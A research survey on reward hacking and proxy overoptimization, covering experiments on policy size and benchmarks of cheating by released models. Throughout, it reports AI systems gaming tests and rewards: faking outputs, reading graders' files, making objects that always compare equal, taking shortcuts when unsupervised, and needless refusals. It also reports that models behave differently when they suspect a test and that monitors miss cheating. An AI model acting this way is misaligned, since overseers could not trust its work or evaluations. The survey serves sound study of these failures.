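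Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The rise and fall in true reward therefore seems more general than either formula.

In the same experiments, larger models overoptimized less. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and got worse almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model degraded less and, under one of the methods, showed little or no overoptimization. The smaller models also relied more on crude cues such as summary length. But in DPO the policy also serves as an implicit reward model, so making it larger improves the proxy as well as the policy. We therefore can't infer from this result how a larger policy would behave against a fixed proxy.

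Raychev and colleagues kept the proxy fixed, using a judge with 4 billion parameters. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies wrote better stories, according to a gold model with 32 billion parameters. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, the larger policies' gold ratings peaked sooner. The ratings of policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their highest after about 460 training steps, but the 4-billion policy's peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion policy's around step 130.

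This fits the idea that a larger policy finds a proxy's weaknesses sooner, but the larger policy may simply have moved further with each training step. Raychev and colleagues counted steps, and their records of KL divergence were too incomplete to rule this out. The larger policy also reached the highest peak before its decline. Their gold model, which learned from votes on Reddit stories, is a questionable measure of true reward. For one pair of 4-billion-parameter models, 94 percent of the highest-rated policy's stories opened with the same line. The gold model rated these stories highly, though people would probably call the repetition exploitation.

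### Checkers and rubrics

Since 2025, much training has replaced the learned reward model with a verifier, such as a program that checks the answer to a maths problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that this still leaves a gap between the reward and the quality of the response, because the verifier checks only the outcome, and a correct answer can come from a guess or invented reasoning. A pass/fail verifier also gives the same reward to a correct response and to an incorrect one that passes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training then favors the incorrect response.

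For subjects such as medicine, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies against a weak verifier and a strong one, then measured the share of newly credited criteria that three leading models all rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

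On an independent medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. Policy size made little difference. On medical questions, policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' result over a wider range of sizes.

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at what the exploits were, which few studies of overoptimization do. They sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by whether the verifier had credited an answer that met only part of the criterion, credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training. This counts against the claim that more optimization brings more extreme methods, at least in this setting, where a policy could change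 only the text of its answers. A language model did the sorting, however, and broad categories can hide changes within them.

The policy still exploited the rubric when trained with the strong verifier, because a better verifier can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while judges who didn't use it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate and less concise.

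In all these experiments, the true objective is a score from another model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) instead uses a task that a program can score exactly. A policy with 4 billion parameters had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request with ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The program could identify which features had caused each decision, so it could score every explanation.

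One flawed verifier rewarded any explanation whose features were enough to determine the decision. If the rules block guests from deleting files, "guest" and "delete" are enough, but a list of all ten features would also be rewarded. After 150 training steps, this verifier's score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average. The policy trained on the flawed verifier had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing about eight features when three were enough.

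Other flawed verifiers had different effects. The policy learned almost nothing from one that checked only whether the decision was right, because nearly every answer already passed. Verifiers with random errors slowed learning, and those that usually ranked explanations correctly did no harm. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it scored too generously. Together with a short trial run, these measurements predicted which kind of failure would follow. The verifier that rewarded padding did some damage in all ten replications, and in seven the damage was clearly larger than chance would explain, but its size varied too much to predict.

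Arunkumar and colleagues predicted the padding before they trained the model, which is rare in this literature. They had designed the flaw in the verifier themselves, an advantage that most developers lack. But they could not predict the size of the loss. Gao and colleagues could predict the size, but not the form the loss would take.

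## Do larger policies exploit the same flawed reward more?

When Gao and colleagues made a policy five times larger, the gap between proxy and true reward hardly changed. Pan and colleagues varied policy size by factors of 100 to 10,000, and the larger policies did worse on the true objective for five of their nine proxies. Later experiments with language models have given mixed results. The effect of size seems to depend largely on how easily a small policy can find the flaw, and on whether extra size also makes a policy better at the intended task.

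### Nine flawed proxies

Pan and colleagues trained policies for four simulated tasks. In the traffic simulation, the policy set the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among cars that imitated human drivers. In an epidemic modelled on Austin, Texas, it could tighten, relax or keep the social-distancing rules each day. In the other two, it flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid and gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. They trained every policy from scratch, using neural networks of many sizes for each proxy.

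| Job | What was wrong with the proxy | True reward in larger policies | Abrupt shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Did not fall | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Fell | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Fell | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Fell | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | Did not fall | No |
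| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Fell | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalty for jerky movement too small | Did not fall | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting in place of game score | Did not fall | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost of treatment | Fell | No |

Four of the proxies measured the right things but gave one of them too little weight, and only one of these four proxies did harm as policies grew. The other five measured either something other than the true objective or only part of it, and four of them did harm. This agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory, in which harm comes from what a proxy omits. Pan and colleagues invented the flaws, however, so the count of five in nine is a poor guide to how often larger policies do harm elsewhere.

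In the highway merge, where larger policies parked the joining car on the ramp, the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten cars are driving along the highway at 20 metres per second and an eleventh is waiting to join. If it merges, the others have to make room, and all eleven travel at 17. If it stops on the ramp, the ten keep going at 20 and the average is 200/11, or about 18.2. Parking therefore raises the proxy, although the parked car never reaches its destination and the average commute gets longer. With only two cars on the highway, parking would give an average of 13.3, and merging would score higher. Parking raises the average when the cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp, as they did in the simulation.

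Two of the other failures are less clear-cut. In the epidemic, larger policies imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because people may resent restrictions that come before any visible sign of infection. In the insulin task, larger policies made dangerous drops in blood sugar less likely but used more insulin, and the true objective was to keep costs down. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units. The larger policies used more than that per visit avoided. Still, many patients would prefer the safer treatment, and someone who chose health as the true objective would count the larger policies as a success. The traffic cases are better evidence of exploitation, since nobody wants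 a car that won't join the road.

In Riverraid, by contrast, the true score rose with the proxy as policies grew larger. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true objective was the game score, which players raise mostly by destroying enemies. Larger policies steered better, so they shot less and survived longer, but they also passed more checkpoints, which earn points. Some policies found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation ran on, which earned them a high proxy reward. Pan and colleagues do not connect this bug to larger size.

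### Other ways to make a policy stronger

Pan and colleagues also kept the size fixed and changed the training time, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations.

They varied training time in Riverraid, using a proxy that penalized jerky movement too lightly. The proxy and true rewards both rose at first, but the true reward fell as training continued. In their experiments on policy size, this kind of flaw did no harm as the policy grew, so the same flaw can be harmless under one kind of optimizer strength and harmful under another.

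To vary precision, they rounded the car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true reward. In the epidemic, they gave the policy better information by testing more of the population for infection. The true reward fell slightly, and the proxy again showed no clear change.

These last two results only partly fit the usual theory, which predicts that a stronger optimizer damages the true objective because it gains on the proxy. Here, the stronger optimizer gained almost nothing on the proxy. Several behaviors may have scored about equally well on the proxy, and the extra ability may have changed which one the policy learned. The gap between the proxy and true rewards still widened, which supports that part of the comparative claim, but each result comes from a single test in a single environment.

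### Why an abrupt shift is hard to foresee

In four of the five harmful cases, the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped at a particular network size. Pan and colleagues call these jumps phase transitions, after sudden physical changes such as water freezing. Someone who had trained only networks below the threshold would have seen cars merging reasonably well at every size, and would have expected the same from larger networks if they extrapolated the trend. Gao and colleagues' curves bend gradually, so the early part of a curve helps predict the rest, but results from below a threshold don't help predict a jump. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating trends is not enough to make a system safe.

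Before any training, a designer could have worked out from the arithmetic of average speed that parking was a possible exploit, but predicting the size of network that would adopt it is much harder. The jump may also look sharper than the underlying change, because a car either merges or doesn't. If a network's estimate of the value of parking rises slowly and passes its estimate for merging, the behavior changes all at once. Measuring those estimates might then give a warning that average scores don't, although Pan and colleagues did not test this.

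They also tested two other possible warning signs. For each policy, they measured the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over 30 runs. It was usually strongly positive, even where larger policies exploited the proxy, so a high correlation did not guarantee safety. But the one proxy with a negative correlation was average speed at the merge, their best-known example, so a designer who could measure the true reward would have had reason to distrust it.

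They also built detectors that compared a new policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Guessing would rank a bad policy above an acceptable one 50 percent of the time. When the proxy was average speed, the two detectors that averaged the differences in behavior did so 53 and 55 percent of the time. A third, which used the range of the differences, scored 71 percent on that proxy but only 57 percent when the proxy measured speed near the merge. These were simple first attempts, and each did badly on at least one task.

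### Language models and a reward for refusing

Unlike Pan and colleagues' networks, language models have learned a great deal before reinforcement learning begins. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer questions about images. The models should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones.

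They compared two reward designs. The outcome-only reward took account of whether the request was risky and whether the model had refused, but ignored the content of the answer. Refusing a risky request earned 3 points and answering it lost 3. Answering a harmless request earned 1.5 and refusing it lost 1.5. If p is the model's estimate of the chance that a request is risky, the expected rewards are

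$$\text{refuse: } 3p-1.5(1-p)=4.5p-1.5,\qquad \text{answer: } -3p+1.5(1-p)=1.5-4.5p.$$

Refusing earns more reward than answering whenever the probability p that a request is risky is above one third, so a model maximizing reward would refuse many requests that are probably harmless. In the main training set, 234 of the 649 requests were risky. A model that refused everything without looking at the picture or question would have averaged 0.12 points, while one that answered everything would have averaged −0.12. The reward also subtracted a hundredth of a point per word, which further favored refusals because they are short.

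The answer-aware reward halved the weight on whether a reply refused or answered, and added up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer. If a helpful reply to a harmless request contained half of the reference words, it would get about 2.6 points before the adjustment for length, while a refusal would get −0.75 plus a little for any words in common. The reward still did not measure whether the reply was true of the image.

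A much larger model, which took no part in the training, then judged whether each reply to 320 test questions showed hacking, such as a needless refusal or a generic answer. It also scored the replies from 0 to 10 and compared them with the policy's replies from before reinforcement learning.

| Parameters | Hacking, outcome-only reward | Hacking, answer-aware reward | Average change in score, answer-aware reward |
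|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | +0.21 |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | +0.48 |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | +0.01 |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | +0.22 |

Hacking fell with size under both rewards, the opposite of what the comparative claim suggests for this kind of strength. A larger model can probably tell risky requests from harmless ones more reliably, so it is less often uncertain enough for the reward to favor refusal. But most of the drop under the outcome-only reward came below 8 billion parameters. The difference between 8 and 32 billion is less than one percentage point, or about three of the 320 replies.

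Using a larger model did not fix the outcome-only reward either. With 32 billion parameters, 54.9 percent of the model's replies were worse than before training, and its average score fell by 0.64. The share of worse replies was three times the share that the judge called hacking. The length penalty may explain some of the difference, because the reward gave a short, vague answer more points than a long, useful one. With the answer-aware reward, 26.4 percent of the same model's replies got worse, though its average score improved.

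The judge counted generic or irrelevant answers as hacks, but a small model may give those because it can't do better. Part of the decline in hacking rates with size could therefore be ordinary improvement in skill. However, Yao and colleagues found that in several of their settings, including both rewards at 32 billion parameters, replies that gained reward during training were hacks more often than replies in general. So training did reward bad replies, even in the largest model.

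In a separate stress test, they gave 5 points for one exact sentence of refusal and deducted a point for most other replies. The effect of model size then depended on the training algorithm. With GRPO, hacking stayed between 48 and 53 percent for models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. With DAPO, it fell from 67.2 to 45.5 percent as model size increased. With RLOO, it stayed near 67 percent, but the share of replies to harmless requests that got worse rose with size from 79.5 to 86.1 percent. So the larger model did worse by the true objective in one case, but only under an absurd reward and with one of three algorithms.

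### An exploit that every size can find

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on small games presented as text maps. Each game had an observed reward, used for training, and a hidden reward that measured what the designers wanted. None of the models did well on either reward before training.

One game is a simplified boat race in which the agent is supposed to complete laps and is rewarded for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. At every model size, the trained policy repeatedly stepped onto an arrow and back. The 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, while completing laps would earn a hidden reward of about 50.

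The loop was apparently not the best way to raise the observed reward. A model with 235 billion parameters, which Çağatan and Zhao tested without training it on the game, completed laps and got about 24 on the observed reward and 48 on the hidden one. The trained policies had settled on the loop because they found it immediately, and Çağatan and Zhao think this happened because the models were competent. In their account, a model that can read the map heads straight for the nearest reward, training reinforces that, and the policy never tries a full lap. A policy that searched more widely would have done better on both rewards. The exploitation in this case came from too little search, whereas in the theory it usually comes from too much.

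Another game has a shortcut that loses the agent points only when a supervisor is present, though the designers want the agent to always avoid it. Hidden reward stayed near zero in the smaller models. In two of three runs with 7 billion parameters, it reached about 10, while observed reward reached about 25. With 14 billion parameters, hidden reward was about 25 and observed reward about 40. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower in the largest model, but it is about 15 points for both sizes in these rounded figures. They stopped the 14-billion runs in both games early because of the cost. The safest reading is that larger models got better at the game without giving up the shortcut.

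Çağatan and Zhao tried changing the training by giving credit for individual steps, asking the model to explore, letting it see more of its past moves and rewarding varied output. The model came back to the same strategies each time, except when the reward for variety was so strong that the output became incoherent.

### When the exploit is rare or takes skill

Cheating on a programming test usually takes more knowledge than stepping back and forth or refusing a request, which any model can do. Researchers have found both very little exploitation and a great deal on such tests. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, some as easy as adding a particular comment and others hard for the best open models. EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems and expected them to start cheating. The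 models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Many apparent cheats were real attempts at a solution, with bugs that the weak tests had missed.

EleutherAI then trained several models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to cheat, Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion both found about 35 percent of the exploits. When not asked, GPT-OSS, the smaller model, still cheated about 25 percent of the time and Qwen less than 5 percent. In a comparison of sizes that mixes model families, a difference in how often models cheat without being asked could therefore easily look like an effect of size.

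Exploitation also depends on how often a model already produces the exploit. EleutherAI's *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* (2026) is a version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model trained on documents explaining how to exploit the tests. Reinforcement learning made it cheat almost every time within tens of steps when many of the problems allowed the three kinds of exploit it already used, but not when those problems were diluted with others.

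The time an exploit takes to spread depends heavily on its starting frequency. Suppose training doubles the odds of an exploit every ten steps. An exploit that appears in 2 percent of attempts would reach half of them after about 56 steps, and one that appears in 0.01 percent after about 133. The rarer one would take even longer if it never appeared in the early attempts, because training can't reinforce something the policy hasn't tried. Prime Intellect, an AI company, similarly found in its own tests that the starting frequency could predict whether an exploit would take over, but that no frequency was low enough to be safe.

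*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Black et al., 2026) reports consistent cheating across a range of open models at the UK's AI Security Institute. The models had between 7 and 120 billion parameters, according to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. But the experimenters had told the models about the exploits, in the prompt or through training documents, so the models did not have to find them.

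Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. For example, a program could return an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. In the 14-billion-parameter model, which they studied most closely, the exploit rate levelled off near 0.65. The share of its programs passing the flawed tests rose to 0.86, while the share passing the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. They say that larger models began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them, but add that a model can use this ability either to cheat or to satisfy both the tests and the task, so the observation does not establish that larger models cheat more.

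### Exploits compete with honest solutions

A larger model may be better at both cheating and the task, and what training reinforces depends on the balance between the two. For example, before reinforcement learning, with a prompt that asked for cheating, EleutherAI's modified model solved 7.9 percent of attempts honestly and exploited the tests in 2.1 percent. The original Qwen model solved 15.3 percent honestly and exploited the tests in 0.9 percent. Exploits made up about 21 percent of the modified model's successes and about 6 percent of the original's. If the reward treats both kinds of success alike, that share roughly indicates what training will strengthen.

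Suppose a small model solves 10 percent of problems honestly and cheats on 2 percent, so one success in six is an exploit. If a larger model solves 30 percent honestly and cheats on 3 percent, the share falls to one in eleven. On harder problems, the larger model might solve only 12 percent honestly and cheat on 6 percent, which raises the share to one in three. The share of successes that are exploits can therefore rise or fall with model size, depending on the problems. Prime Intellect reports that tasks of medium difficulty resisted exploitation best, because the hidden reward for cheating faced stronger competition there.

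What a policy can do before it trains on the reward also matters. The networks in Pan and colleagues' simulations started untrained and had to learn everything from the reward, so their size limited which behaviors they could learn. A larger network could learn both merging and parking. Even the smallest language models in these experiments could already refuse a request or step back and forth, so larger models had no new exploit to discover in those tasks. They did have more skill to apply to the task itself, as Riverraid's larger policies did.

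The language-model experiments also covered a much narrower range of sizes. The largest model was 16 times the size of the smallest in Yao and colleagues' experiments, and about 9 times in Çağatan and Zhao's. A threshold like the one at the highway merge could lie outside such a range. Yao and colleagues also penalized models for moving far from their starting point and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which kept optimization modest at every size. Their results are good evidence that larger models exploit an easily found flaw less often under that kind of training, but weak evidence about a larger model that trains for much longer against a flaw that smaller models can't find.

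## Do more capable released language models cheat more often?

In the experiments on policy size, researchers picked a flawed reward and trained models of different sizes against it. Released models are already trained when evaluators get them, and they differ in size, training data, amount of reinforcement learning and what their developers did to stop them cheating. Evaluators who gave several released models the same tasks in 2025 and 2026 found exploit rates that rose with capability, rates that fell and rates with no trend. The rate seems to depend more on how a developer trained a model than on how capable the model is.

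### Rates that rise

METR gives models software tasks to estimate their time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, had a record cheating rate. METR gave no percentage for that rate, but its time horizon estimates show how much the cheating mattered.

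| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. GPT-5.6 Sol apparently cheated on every attempt at several of the long tasks, because METR had no data left for them after it excluded the attempts in which the model cheated. A record rate is still weak evidence of a trend, since the newest of ten models would have the highest rate one time in ten even if cheating had nothing to do with capability. METR also thinks the rate depends on the wording of its tasks and on the prompts in its harness, the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results.

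According to Rogero, two other groups found that cheating rose with capability, with exceptions. ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published in 2025, consists of programming tasks whose tests no honest program can pass, so any model that passes must have cheated. More capable models cheated more often, except within Anthropic's Claude family. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, also found a rise, except among OpenAI's GPT models. In one part of its study, an auditing model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix software problems and classified 63 percent of the successful fixes as coming from looking up a known solution. No developer was the exception in both studies, but it is fairly easy to find a pattern if a researcher can set aside whichever model family breaks it.

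ImpossibleBench has the advantage that passing proves cheating. But its tasks can't be passed honestly, so a stronger model can't use its extra skill to succeed without the exploit. A model might also notice that a test contradicts its instructions and openly repair it, which few people would call cheating.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise that last objection in *CheatBench*, a test from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It covers ten kinds of work, and in most of them the researchers plant a clue that leads to an answer the model shouldn't use. For example, a model has to work out where someone took a photograph, and the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. Trying to open the file counts as cheating, even if the attempt fails, but noticing the pointer doesn't. On 69 matched examples from four kinds of work, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than the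 newer GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older models found fewer of the clues, but they also cheated less often when they found one, so searching skill doesn't fully explain the difference.

The rates by category are less uniform. These are the five categories that match most directly between the older and newer models, in percent.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
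|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 95 | 35 | 100 | 53 | 100 |
| Drawing competition | 10 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| Protein design | 5 | 70 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Reports for clients | 30 | 55 | 100 | 5 | 40 |
| Software repair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 66 | 12 | 69 |

Google's newer model cheated far more than its older one. GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra had nearly the same average cheating rate, because Astra cheated much more than GPT-5 on protein design and much less on creative writing. A test on only one of these categories could have shown a steep rise or a steep fall. GPT-6 Sol, from the same generation as Astra, cheated about twice as often as Astra.

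### Rates with no clear direction

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked five models to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. Each task had rules about which systems and methods the models could use. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a model as cheating if it broke a rule or went outside the task's scope, for instance by searching the internet for the solution. A language model read the record of every run and flagged the cheating. Each model made 475 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The Decoder reports the cheating rates.

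The sampling error of a rate p measured over n runs is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For GPT-5.4, p is 0.141 and n is 475, so the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. The true rate probably lies within about two standard errors of the measured one.

| Model | Developer | Exploit rate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% | 11.0 to 17.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% | 8.5 to 14.2% |
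| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% | 9.6 to 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% | 6.5 to 11.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% | 5.4 to 10.2% |

The cheating rates of the three OpenAI models are too close to rank. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 1.5 points less often than GPT-5.4, and the standard error of that difference is 2.2 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 3. The data rule out a doubling of the rate between those two models but not a modest rise.

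Cheating rates differ more clearly between developers. OpenAI's models cheated in 12.7 percent of their 1,425 runs and Anthropic's in 8.4 percent of their 950, a difference of more than three standard errors. These calculations treat every run as independent, but the runs probably include repeated attempts at the same tasks, in which case the true uncertainty is larger. AISI concludes that training techniques, including those meant to align a model with its developer's intentions, substantially affect how often it cheats.

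GPT-5.6 Sol set METR's record but was unremarkable on AISI's hacking tasks. The results don't contradict each other, since METR's software tasks included very long ones and AISI's tasks had different rules. But they show that a model's rank on one test is a poor guide to its rank on another.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer jobs with tools, such as cleaning data or finding records in a large log. Rules checked the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, including reading the grader's private files and faking the output of a skipped step. The exploit rate ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

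Thaman also reports each model's success rate, a rough measure of capability on these tasks. Across the 13 models, the correlation between success and exploit rate is only 0.26, too weak to distinguish from no relationship with so few models. It rises to 0.61 without the two Claude models that had an exploit rate of zero. Those two had some of the highest success rates, so they lower the correlation, as Claude did in ImpossibleBench.

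Thaman's upper bound of 1.3 percent for the zeros may be too low. It treats each of the six steps in a set of tasks as a separate observation, which gives about 275 observations per model. But each model attempted only 40 sets and 35 chains of linked tasks. If the steps within a set tend to have the same outcome, so that there are effectively 75 observations, a zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 5 percent.

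### Rates that fall

*SpecBench* is the main evidence that proxy exploitation falls as capability rises, though it measures the gap between visible and hidden test scores rather than an exploit rate. Its 30 tasks range from writing a small program that reads a data format to writing an entire operating system. The gap depends strongly on task length, and in the worst tenth of runs it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. People tend to give longer tasks to stronger models, so in ordinary use the gap could stay level or widen even if it narrows on a fixed set of tasks.

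Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, launched a public tracker in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that runs 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with each scenario repeated five times. A model counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, crosses a boundary it shouldn't, or reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

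OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0 to 19.5 percent. The earlier Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Anthropic's and Google's newer models cheated less than their older ones.

If each model was run 125 times, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated about once. A model with a true cheating rate of 3 percent would do that well about one time in nine, so the ranking among the best few models means little. The difference between 4 and 60 percent is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

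### What else changes along with capability

Newer models have generally had more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so differences between old and new models may partly reflect that training. Thaman tried to separate its effect from that of capability by comparing DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's success rate was only 3 points higher, but it cheated in 13.9 percent of observations, against 0.6 percent for V3. The two models differ in all of their later training, so Thaman doesn't claim to have isolated reinforcement learning as the cause.

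*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four such pairs of open models in eight settings. In one, a customer-service model has to send every customer a link for rating its work, and it games the measure if it withholds the link more often from rude customers than from friendly ones. In another, a sales model can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In all four pairs, the model with more reinforcement learning gamed the measure 32 to 170 percent more often. The average increase was 301 percent in programming settings and 43 percent in the others. Some of the models without this training couldn't carry out the more complicated tasks, so part of the increase reflects a greater ability to cheat, not a greater tendency to do so.

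The DeepSeek results also depend heavily on the choice of models and tasks. R1-Zero cheated 23 times as often as V3 on Thaman's tasks. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek also developed from V3, cheated 56 percent more often than V3.

One of their experiments avoids the problem of differing training by varying how much the same model reasons before it answers. All six models tested gamed their instructions more often at high effort than at low effort, though in three cases the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models, however, gamed their instructions at least as often with no separate reasoning as at any effort level. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues therefore call the effect of reasoning effort weakly positive.

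A fixed test gets easier as models improve, which can hide a rise in cheating. Thaman made a harder version of each task with more data, tighter limits and misleading files, but left the opportunities to cheat unchanged. The typical honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23. No model's exploit rate fell, and nearly all rose noticeably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 1.8 percent and OpenAI's o3 from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. The Claude increase is too small to be convincing by itself, but the pattern across models is clear. A falling rate on an old test may therefore mean only that the test has become too easy.

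Imperfect detection can also hide an increase in cheating. In a hypothetical case, a weaker model cheats in 12 percent of runs and the monitor catches 90 percent of them, while a stronger model cheats in 18 percent and the monitor catches 60 percent. The measured rate would be 10.8 percent for both. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because monitors can miss cheating. Asking the models doesn't solve the problem, since when AISI asked them about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

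The measured rate of cheating can depend heavily on how closely people check for it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study by the security company Dreadnode, which ran 22 models on 23 hacking challenges under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 records individually. With the ordinary prompt, the models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in 0.3 percent of the logs from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges. The models and conditions differed, so better auditing is only part of the explanation, but a trend pieced together from studies like these could mostly reflect changes in how closely people checked.

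Models can also recognize that they are being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues rarely saw a model mention this, but they cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some planted-clue scenarios when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of the two models with a rate of zero on Thaman's benchmark, so some of its good behavior there may depend on suspecting a test. But Phan and colleagues found that models in CheatBench cheated no less often in attempts where they voiced a suspicion that their honesty was being tested.

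The rate of cheating also depends on the harness and the wording of the task. Phan and colleagues ran six models both in their developers' own harnesses and in a general one. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6 percent of cases in Meta's harness and 96.6 percent in the general one, while GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed. In the chess task, rewriting a single sentence sharply reduced cheating. The original sentence required the model to beat the best chess programs, and the new one required it to show its ability against other players. Perhaps the models had read the original as permission to use a chess program.

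### Comparing models from the same developer

Comparing successive models from the same company removes some of these differences, though companies also change their training between models. The tests described so far allow nine such comparisons.

| Tasks | Developer | Models, older to newer | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman's jobs with tools | OpenAI | GPT-4o, o1, o3 | 0.9, 6.8, 11.8% |
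| Thaman's jobs with tools | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6, 3.9, 0.0% |
| AISI's hacking tasks | OpenAI | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.1, 11.4, 12.6% |
| CheatBench, five categories | OpenAI | GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra | 28, 32% |
| CheatBench, five categories | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12, 69% |
| CheatBench, nine categories | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 | 49, 11% |
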